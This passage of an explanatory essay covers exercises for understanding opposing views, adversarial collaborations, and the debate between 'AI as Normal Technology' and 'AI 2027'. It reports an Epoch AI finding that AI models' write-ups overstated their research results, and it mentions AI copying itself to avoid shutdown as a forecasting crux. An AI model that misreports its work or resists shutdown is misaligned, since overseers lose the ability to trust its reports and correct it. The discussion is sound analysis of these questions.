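In *The Scout Mindset*, Galef recommends several thought experiments for noticing one's own bias. In the selective skeptic test, a person imagines that a piece of evidence supported the other side and asks how credible it would seem then. Galef looked for and found flaws in the method of a paper claiming that soldier mindset makes people successful, then realized she would have happily cited it if it had reached the opposite conclusion. She then rechecked the studies she was planning to cite in her favor and had to discard most of them.

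The double standard test applies the same idea to behavior. A voter who excuses a politician for breaking a promise can ask how they would have reacted if the other party's leader had done it. Three more tests change something else about the situation:

- In the outsider test, people ask what someone without their history would do in their place.
- In the conformity test, they ask whether they would keep an opinion if everyone around them gave it up.
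- In the status quo bias test, they ask whether they would choose their present situation if they weren't already in it.

The selective skeptic test has the best evidence because it is almost the same as the instruction from 1984. The main difference is that a researcher reminded the students to use it, while Galef's readers have to notice for themselves when they need it. The outsider test has some indirect support. In one experiment, Americans judged statistics about immigration and gun policy in a somewhat less partisan way when asked to think like an unbiased expert. But nobody seems to have run a trial of the tests as Galef teaches them, or checked whether her readers still use them a month later.

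All of these tests also depend on people correctly predicting how they would react in an imaginary situation. A partisan may sincerely believe that they would have been just as forgiving of the other party. Galef does not treat the answers as proof of anything. If a person's judgment changes when they imagine the parties switched, they have a reason to look for the cause, which may be a relevant difference between the cases.

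### Comparing several readings of the same data

Another way to interrupt a hasty judgment is to show people more than one interpretation before they commit to one. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) tried this with 76 Brown University students, who interpreted the results of invented experiments, including some on gun control, police training and affirmative action.

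Ballarini and Sloman had some students look at data and give their conclusion, while others first had to choose the best of several readings. For a table like the one in Kahan's experiment, one reading compared only the largest numbers, another compared the differences between numbers, and a third correctly compared the ratios. Ballarini and Sloman measured bias as the gap in correct answers between problems whose results suited the students' politics and those whose results didn't.

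| | More numerate students | Less numerate students |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, without the readings | 43% | 28% |
| Correct answers, with the readings | 68% | 13% |
| Bias, without the readings | 25 points | 26 points |
| Bias, with the readings | 3 points | 11 points |

Students who were good with numbers became more accurate and less biased. They could apparently recognize the right method when they saw it beside the wrong ones, even if they wouldn't have looked for it. Students who were weaker with numbers became less biased but even less accurate. Their drop in bias may mean little, because a group that gets only 13% of its answers right has little room to do better on results it likes than on results it dislikes.

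The experiment was small, and nearly all the students were liberal. About a third of the more numerate students who saw the readings suspected that the study was about bias or were otherwise suspicious of it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) say in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that the experiment should carry little weight.

Connor and colleagues tried a looser version of the exercise with 746 people, mainly British. Participants spent ten minutes researching medicine or immigration before seeing a table about a skin cream or an immigration policy. Some used rbutr, a website that links articles to rebuttals, and the rest searched the internet freely. Both groups performed about equally, and only 43% of all answers were correct, which is worse than guessing.

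The website had technical problems, and because every participant did some research, the experiment can't show whether research was better than none. But the result isn't surprising, because reading rebuttals about immigration in general doesn't teach anyone to compare ratios in a table. Ballarini and Sloman's students, by contrast, had the competing readings in front of them while they looked at the data.

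### Arguing the other side

In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned Caplan's test into an exercise that might improve how people feel about each other. They recruited 203 American students with opinions on subjects such as abortion rights, student debt relief, mask mandates and military support for Ukraine. Each student argued either their own side or the opposite one.

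In the writing version, students had about 25 minutes to write a persuasive case. In the debate version, they prepared for about as long and then argued with another student for 25 minutes in an anonymous chat. Other students later guessed who was pretending and chose the better argument. To earn the full bonus, a student had to seem both sincere and persuasive.

The researchers asked students to rate their opinions on a five-point scale and their warmth toward people on each side from 0 to 100. They asked before the exercise, right after it, and about two weeks later. The table covers students who argued against their own view. In the last two rows, 1 means a move of one step away from their original opinion, such as from "strongly agree" to "agree".

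| | Wrote for the other side | Debated for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Felt warmer right after | about 60% | about 45% |
| Felt warmer two weeks later | 38% | nearly 50% |
| Average change of opinion right after | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Average change of opinion two weeks later | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Writing produced the largest immediate gain in warmth, but the average gain was no longer detectable two weeks later. The gain after debate was smaller at first but still detectable at the follow-up. Changes of opinion lasted in both groups.

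The size of the gain in warmth is hard to interpret. Gamba and colleagues report average gains of 0.45 after writing and 0.26 after debate. At the follow-up, the average for writing had fallen to −0.15 and the average for debate had risen to 0.37. These figures are supposed to be points on the 0–100 scale, but students answered with a slider that moved in steps of ten, and a few dozen such answers could hardly reveal a change of less than half a point. The figures may be in some other unit, such as standard deviations.

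It is also too early to conclude that debate has longer-lasting effects than writing. The researchers randomly assigned students to a side, but not to writing or debate. They held the debates in 2023 and early 2024 and the writing sessions in fall 2024, around a presidential election. Only 25 students wrote for the other side, and 13 of them answered the follow-up. When the researchers compared the groups' gains in warmth directly, they found no clear difference.

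Students were randomly assigned a side, so the fairest comparison is between those who did the same version of the exercise but argued different sides. Among the debaters, those who argued the opposite side gained slightly more warmth than those who argued their own, but both times the difference could easily be due to chance. The lasting gain may therefore have come from taking part in a friendly debate rather than from switching sides. Switching sides clearly affected opinions right after both exercises, but two weeks later the effect was detectable only among the writers.

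The two students in each debate agreed with each other, but one pretended not to. The students who argued for the other side therefore never met anyone who held that view. They could draw only on what they already knew, what they found while preparing, and what they made up.

### Why a change of opinion is not understanding

The students who argued best or seemed most sincere did not change more than the rest. If understanding the other side had caused the change, the best imitators should probably have changed most. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the estimates were imprecise and the judges were whichever students attended the session, not people who held the view, as in Brand and colleagues' study. Students could also use language models to prepare, so a convincing argument was not always their own work. Gamba and colleagues did ask students how well they understood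 each side, but people's confidence in their understanding is a poor guide to its accuracy.

Competitive debaters show more clearly how opinions can change without any gain in understanding. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Organizers randomly assigned them to argue for or against motions on subjects such as free movement in the European Union. They had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic.

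Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely relevant facts were to be true and how likely the side for the motion was to win in the other rooms. They also let the debaters divide money between charities, one of which was aligned with one side of the motion. Debaters were more likely to believe facts that helped their assigned side and to think that side had the better case. The charity choices showed only weak signs of the same effect.

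The two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, both on facts and in confidence. If answers follow a bell curve, about 60% of those arguing for a motion were more favorable to it than the average debater arguing against it. The gap was only about a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies, but these were experienced debaters with money at stake. Raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros did not clearly reduce the effect.

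Chance had decided which way the debaters moved, so they can't all have changed their minds because they understood the subject better. They moved partly because they had thought of more arguments for their own side. Suppose a motion has equally good arguments for and against it, and each argument a debater thinks of doubles the odds for the side it supports. Someone who starts at 50% and thinks of four arguments for the motion and two against ends up with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. A debater who prepared the other side in the same way ends up at 20%. Both judged each argument correctly but didn't allow for having looked mostly on one side.

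Hearing the other side did not undo this. After an hour of debate, people reported more arguments for the opposing side than before, so they had learned something about its case, but the gap between the two sides was about the same size. Schwardmann and colleagues can't rule out a modest change, though.

Someone who argues against their own view may persuade themselves, and end up closer to their opponents for reasons the opponents don't share. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that writing such arguments changes attitudes. In 39 laboratories in 19 countries, 4,898 people wrote an essay either for a position they rejected or on a neutral subject. Afterward, those who had argued for the position opposed it less than those who had written the neutral essay.

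The study tested cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that acting against one's opinions is uncomfortable and that people may change their opinions to relieve the discomfort. They should do so more if they feel they chose to act that way. A 1983 experiment with ten people in each group had found a huge effect of this kind. Vaidis and colleagues reminded some writers that they were free to refuse and simply told others to write, but the two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly.

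Replying to critics in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) agree that this doesn't disprove the theory. One reason is that the people who were simply told to write still felt fairly free, which may have weakened the comparison. So it's still unclear why the essays changed people's attitudes. The researchers also didn't test whether people who held the position would have recognized it in the essays.

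People who change their opinions more may even be imitating an opponent's arguments less accurately. Catapano and colleagues found that writers changed their opinions less after imagining an opponent, although the arguments they wrote may have been closer to the opponent's own.

### Games that teach people about bias

Longer training might do more than a single exercise. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared computer games with videos about cognitive biases. The games explained the biases, let players make decisions in which they were likely to show them, and then gave each player feedback. City, University of London reports how much each kind of training reduced bias:

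| Biases | Game, right after | Game, later | Video, right after | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot, confirmation bias, fundamental attribution error | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Anchoring, projection, representativeness | 32% | 24% | 25% | 19% |

Several of these biases matter in disputes between frameworks. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, or to interpret evidence that way. The bias blind spot is the belief that others are more biased than oneself. The fundamental attribution error is explaining people's behavior by their character when their circumstances would explain it better. Projection is assuming that others think as one does.

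*A way to change adult behaviors* (Bownds, 2016) notes that people were still doing better two months after the training, on a different version of the test. But they may only have learned to spot test questions about the three biases they were taught. Reducing projection also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because perspective-taking made people less egocentric but no better at judging what others thought.

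Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested whether such training also helps when nobody mentions bias. Business students played one of the games either before or after working on a case in one of their courses. Nobody told them the case was related to the training.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* describes the case, in which a racing team must decide whether to race despite a history of engine failures. The story and the possible winnings make racing attractive, but someone who examines the data carefully should see that the engine is almost certain to fail. Students who had already trained were about 29% less likely to choose to race. Their written explanations also contained fewer arguments for racing, which suggests that they had put less effort into supporting the tempting answer.

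This is better evidence of a useful skill than a test of the same biases right after a lesson. But PsyPost points out that it is a single field experiment, and other kinds of training have often failed to carry over to real decisions. The case also involves no rival framework, so a student might learn to look for reasons against their own plan and still be unable to explain why a sensible person votes for the other party.

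### Practice with a score

The Good Judgment Project gave people a longer course of practice, with clear feedback. In a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events around the world. Philip Tetlock was one of the project's leaders. The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

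Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock report that a course lasting less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the study's four years. An improvement of that size would lower an average score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19. The course, given to forecasters chosen at random, taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, combine several estimates, update when news arrived, and review their mistakes. Forecasters who practiced more also did better, whether or not they had taken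 the course.

This improvement is modest but striking for an hour of training, because the forecasts were about real events over many months. The course also advised forecasters to consider other perspectives, but the published figures don't show how much that advice contributed.

The tournament measured how well people predicted events, not whether they understood other people. But forecasters eventually learned whether they were right, while most people trying to understand an opponent get no such feedback. Someone who writes a steelman, for example, may never show it to the other side. People could also practice predicting their opponents' responses until their scores improved, but nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

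### A practice routine

Someone who wants to practice could combine these exercises, as in the example routine below for an opponent of the death penalty who wants to understand its supporters. No experiment has tested the whole routine or shown how often to repeat it. Each step has a note in italics on whether it is supported by experiments or is conjecture.

1. Ask several supporters what they think and why, and listen to the whole answer. *Tested for accuracy.* Couples who asked each other about specific opinions predicted them much better, but nobody has shown that this works as well for a whole framework.

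2. Restate their view to them, and correct it until they accept it as theirs. *Conjecture.* Rapoport's rules recommend this, and it gives people quick feedback, but researchers have not compared people who practice it with people who don't.

3. Write a short case for the death penalty from premises that supporters hold. Mix it with cases that supporters wrote, and ask other supporters to pick out the imitation. *Conjecture as training for understanding.* Experiments show that writing such a case can change the writer's opinion, which is a different effect and perhaps an unwelcome one.

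4. When a new study of deterrence appears, list its flaws, then ask which of them would still seem serious if the result had been the opposite. *Tested for fairness to evidence*, at least while someone is there to give the reminder.

5. Before drawing a conclusion from the data, write down at least two ways to read them and check the arithmetic of each. *Tested in one small experiment.* This helped people who were good with numbers and made the others less accurate, so anyone unsure of the arithmetic should ask for help.

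6. Predict how supporters will respond to a case they haven't discussed, such as a murderer who is already serving life and kills a guard. Write down a probability for each likely answer, then ask them and keep a record of the scores. *Tested for forecasts of world events, conjecture for understanding opponents.*

7. To feel warmer toward supporters, argue for the death penalty in a friendly anonymous debate. *Partly tested.* Students who argued against their own view in such debates still felt warmer on average about two weeks later, but switching sides may not have been the reason.

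8. Before changing one's own opinion, compare how much time went into finding arguments for each side, and spend more on the side that got less. *Conjecture.* It follows from the finding that debaters persuaded themselves partly by preparing one side more than the other.

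## What happens when opposing camps try to understand each other?

A person can do most of these exercises alone, or with an opponent who only answers questions. If both sides are willing, they can also agree on a test of their dispute before anyone knows the result. Psychologists call this kind of joint research adversarial collaboration.

### How an adversarial collaboration works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method because he disliked the usual scientific quarrel, in which one side publishes a critique, the other replies, the critic answers the reply, and nobody concedes anything. He described an alternative with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). In outline, it goes like this:

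1. Instead of writing a critique, a researcher proposes a joint study and asks a colleague whom both sides trust to act as arbiter.
2. The two sides agree on the question and on a first experiment. Each says which results would change its mind, at least a little, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records the answers so that nobody can misremember them later.
3. Everyone accepts in advance that the first experiment will be inconclusive. Each side may propose another once the results are in.
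4. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other pulls out.
5. They write one article together. The arbiter reports the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side adds its own discussion of whatever is still in dispute.

The second step matters most because, in terms of Bayes' rule, both sides commit to their likelihoods before they have any reason to adjust them.

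Hertwig and Kahneman tried the procedure on their own dispute, with Mellers as arbiter. In the puzzle they disagreed about, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if people estimated how many women like Linda fit each description and the wording removed an ambiguity in the word "and". Kahneman expected the mistake to persist with one of Hertwig's wordings. After three experiments, they still disagreed about what the results meant and wrote separate conclusions.

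In a 2022 lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman joked that people seem to gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain away a result they dislike.

Kahneman's last collaboration of this kind went better. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' everyday happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed Killingsworth's data with Mellers in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), and found that happiness levels off at about $100,000 among the least happy people and keeps rising among the rest. The 2010 study had used yes-or-no questions, which could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

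Kahneman and Killingsworth already agreed on what they were measuring and what a plateau would look like. Opponents with different frameworks have to work much harder to reach that kind of agreement.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium tried this in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in Nature in April 2025. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain way the parts of a system affect one another. Its supporters expect to find this structure mainly at the back of the brain.

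Leading supporters of both theories agreed on the design and predictions with neutral researchers, who then collected the data. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity using magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head or, in some patients, electrodes inside the brain.

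| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | At the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | In the prefrontal cortex as well | The front carried the kind of image, but little about details such as which way a face was turned |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the image is visible | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout, and the second burst was mostly missing |
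| Which areas synchronize | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between front and back |

Each theory got something right and failed a prediction its own supporters had chosen. Integrated information theory predicted synchrony, which was supposed to reflect the structure that makes experience possible, and workspace theory predicted a second burst, but neither appeared.

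Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasized the lasting activity at the back of the brain and suggested that the electrodes covered too little of it to detect the synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory emphasized the information at the front and suggested that people may not have paid attention to the moment when the image disappeared. Both explanations could be true, but both sides were blaming auxiliary assumptions they had accepted when they approved the design, so the next experiment should test those assumptions.

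The collaboration did not reduce conflict in the field either. After the consortium presented early results in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiment had tested claims about brain areas that other theories could also make, rather than the core of the theory.

That complaint shows a difficulty with testing whole frameworks this way. The two sides need a question that both can answer with a measurement, and such questions tend to bear only indirectly on what they care about most. Still, outsiders learned more from this experiment than from decades of each camp separately testing its own theory, because they could compare what each side said before and after.

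### Looking for cruxes among forecasters

Some disputes are about future events, so no experiment can settle them. The two sides can instead look for a crux, a claim that bears on the main dispute. If someone changed their mind about the crux, they would also change their mind about the main dispute. If events will soon show whether the crux is true, the two sides can wait and see.

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had two camps try to understand each other's views on whether AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about this and 11 who were skeptical. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

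The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The ratio between them fell from 250 to about 170, a small change for so much work. The researchers found some evidence against the obvious explanations, that the participants had not tried hard or had misunderstood each other.

They also asked how much each possible event before 2030 would change people's estimates. Bayes' rule limits the answers, as it did for Joe's drug test. Suppose someone's estimate is 25%, and they think an event has an even chance of happening. If learning that it happened would raise their estimate to 30%, learning that it didn't must lower it to 20%. If their estimate would stay at 25% either way, the event is not a crux for them.

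One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theoretical arguments had, and the worried group said years without one would reassure them. Yet the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The two groups also tended to have different cruxes, so an answer that mattered to one often mattered little to the other.

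The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about the speed of change and how much evidence it takes to conclude that rapid change is coming. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

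### Two frameworks for the future of AI

Much the same disagreement divides two widely read works from April 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI "normal" in the way electricity is, a technology that may transform society, but over decades. Researchers first improve the methods, then companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws adapt. There is a limit to how fast each stage can go. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Benefits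 and harms both arise when people deploy a technology, so society has many chances to influence the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They propose limiting the power people give to AI, for example by monitoring it and restricting its access to other systems.

*AI 2027* focuses mostly on what happens inside AI companies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander's 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project, explains why. AI can help with AI research, and better AI can help more. The reply predicted that this recursive self-improvement would begin within 2 to 10 years and lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Slow change in hospitals and factories would not matter much, because AI companies adopt their own products immediately and face few regulations. Governments and armed forces might follow soon after.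 Limits on AI's power would work only while AI remained close to human ability, so people would need to solve alignment, the problem of making AI want what people want, before AI went far beyond that level.

The two sides even disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Alexander counts people who have tried AI because he thinks the boldest users will determine the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how often people use AI and what they use it for.

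They also complained in the guide that Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us". They think this is hard to avoid, because anyone who interprets a statement from one framework using the other will think its author clueless. This is close to what Kuhn meant by incommensurability. Three of their examples are specific enough to check against what both sides wrote.

### The demand for concrete scenarios

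Narayanan and Kapoor report that when the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and sees their lack of an answer as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think such forecasting only makes sense within the team's framework. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people's choices will shape the future, so they regard their thesis as partly advice.

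Alexander asked only for a probability that AI will transform the world by some date, rather than a scenario. He wanted it because Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers not to prepare much for what lies beyond their horizon. Without a date from them, he guessed 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison of AI with industrialization and electricity, and said openly that he was guessing. He then tried to reason within their framework, arguing that even if a crisis is 25 or 100 years away, people may regret not preparing, as they now regret having overused antibiotics for decades.

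The charge is mostly unfair here. Alexander read too much into a historical analogy, but his question makes sense in either framework, because anyone deciding how much to prepare needs some idea of how long they have. Narayanan and Kapoor later partly answered it themselves, saying in November 2025 that they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

They have a better argument against detailed scenarios. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a forecast of the years up to 2026 that was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he later conceded, poor on its social effects. *AI 2027* has partly repeated this pattern. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their largest error was in how much the public would care about AI, though they doubted their measure of it. The scenario also described China merging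 its AI projects, which had not happened. But readers can see these errors only because the scenario was so specific.

### Is self-improving AI a crux?

Alexander called self-improvement the key disagreement and was surprised to find it "something of a sideshow" in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. They had written that AI research tends to crowd around popular ideas, and that automation of that research would probably increase gradually, without a single breakthrough. Alexander replied that his side also expects gradual change, only very fast, and compared it to the slope of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point but which nobody would want to ski down.

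Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that self-improvement isn't their crux. In 2025 they doubted that anyone was close to it, but they mainly argued that it would not produce superintelligence even if it happened. They said the obstacles lie outside the computer, since a better design does not give an AI system the results of a medical trial, for example.

On this point the charge is half right. Alexander quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, then answers as if their only objection were that research might stagnate. But he discusses outside obstacles elsewhere in the AI Futures Project's reply. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI must learn slowly from the real world, as self-driving cars did over two decades. Alexander points out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the delay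 might come from how inefficiently today's AI learns. He also thinks a superintelligence could persuade officials to cut red tape. The guide doesn't directly answer the point about teenagers. That point would be a weak argument that AI could speed up medical trials, since researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients, however quickly they learn from the results.

Self-improvement is also more of a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor than they say. In a footnote to the guide, they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves self-improving AI. That makes it at least a weak crux by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. The main disagreement, however, is over whether self-improving AI could overcome obstacles outside the laboratory.

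### Does biology limit human ability?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology does not set the limits of human ability. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so people who use it become more capable as it improves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few tasks are like chess, where speed gives computers a decisive advantage. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast elections, and skilled people are already near that limit. So in 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

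Alexander agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people have reached them. The best performer in a city usually beats the best in a village, and the best in the world beats both. Methods also improve. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the best forecasters. Philip Tetlock's research later identified superforecasters who did better, and then came software that combined many people's forecasts. At each stage, someone could have mistaken the current record for the limit. He adds that evolution on the African savanna did not select for forecasting elections, so it is unlikely to have made people as good at it as possible. In a footnote, he grants that human forecasters could still happen to be at the limit.

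Narayanan and Kapoor quote only Alexander's passage about evolution, and ask whether he thinks they believe a time traveler from the savanna could predict elections. They are right that this passage misses their point, since they had said that human ability comes from learning and tools. But the passage is the last part of a longer argument, and his history of forecasting is about learning and tools. They also notice that he thinks human performance can change, and are puzzled that he treats this as an objection to their view. It is a fair objection to part of their view, because if better tools have raised the record several times, it is hard to know that the current record is close to the limit.

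They reply that the limit can move, and that better AI will help both sides of the comparison. This makes their view consistent but harder to test, because people can always borrow whatever the best AI produces. A fairer test would ask whether the people add anything:

human contribution = (Brier score of AI alone) − (Brier score of people using the same AI)

Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive result means the people improved the forecasts. If the result fell to zero or below, forecasting would have become like chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They have not changed their general view. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared a surprising number of tasks to long-range weather forecasting, which nobody can do much better, however intelligent they are.

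Neither side misread the other as badly as this exchange might suggest, but Alexander made a clearer mistake that the guide doesn't mention. He describes Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario as one in which AI remains minimally intelligent, though they had said they expect its capabilities to increase indefinitely. They would have corrected that immediately if he had shown them his summary first.

### From rebuttals to a joint statement

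Narayanan and Kapoor decided not to answer Alexander point by point, because they expected to talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. Kapoor debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan debated Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. They found it much easier to understand someone who could answer immediately. Being able to edit the private conversation before publishing it also helped, because people felt freer to ask stupid questions. Their experience fits the finding that couples predicted each other's opinions better after asking about them, although nobody measured whether these debaters came to understand each other more accurately.

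In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement that Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised until they all accepted it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

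The group had to define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before they could agree on much. They used it to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do. All of them then agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should be more open about safety, and that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

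They still disagreed about when strong AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, each two to four years later than it had been when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor did not think anyone could build it in a laboratory, because in their view it would have to develop through long use in the real world.

The group was not right about everything it agreed on. They thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks, or standard tests, by 2027 or 2028, and by December 2026 it had largely solved many of them. But they expected AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open since 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. If mathematics counts as science,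 this result contradicted the group's expectation about six months after they stated it.

The agreement about the near future also makes the dispute harder to settle. If both frameworks give the same probability to everything that will happen before 2029, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a neutral observer watching until then learns nothing about which is right. The Forecasting Research Institute had run into the same problem, since events before 2030 explained little of its groups' disagreement. The joint statement therefore includes a plan to develop measurements that would distinguish the two futures earlier.

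According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan had already said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. In his 2026 keynote, he said AI agents had become dramatically more accurate over about two years but only 5 to 10 percentage points more reliable. He presumably thinks no assistant has met his condition. A user who happily leaves errands to one may disagree, and no arbiter recorded what would count as working.

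### When AI does AI research

Reports from 2026 on AI doing AI research bear directly on the question Alexander considered the crux. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

In October, Epoch AI published a less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

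Kapoor and Narayanan had reached a similar conclusion with a large team in *AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

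*AI 2027* predicted rapid automation of coding and then of research. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gradual increase and wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months fits the first prediction better. Epoch AI's experiment supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI still lacks something important for original research. Neither report tests their central claim that society will take decades to adapt, because both are about what happens in the laboratory.

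A formula from computer science called Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan mention, helps to locate the remaining disagreement. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose AI does its part of research 100 times as fast. If that part is half of the work, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast, because people still do the other half. If it is 99% of the work, research goes about 50 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect important parts of the work to remain slow, while *AI 2027* predicts that AI will take over nearly all of it.

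Both sides have revised some of their views. In July 2026 Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement is achievable in the laboratory, but that it would not automatically lead to humanlike AI or superintelligence. This does not seem to be a retreat to protect the framework, because the original essay had already said its argument did not depend on how fast AI methods improve, and he added a new prediction, as Lakatos's test requires. He expects near-term self-improvement to help with things a computer can easily check, such as speed and efficiency, and not with creativity.

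The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved in both directions. After postponements in 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August 2026, the forecasters estimated that the world was moving at about 70–90% of the speed in their scenario, with AI speeding up software work less than they had predicted.

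Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also published a simple model of when the automated coder will arrive:

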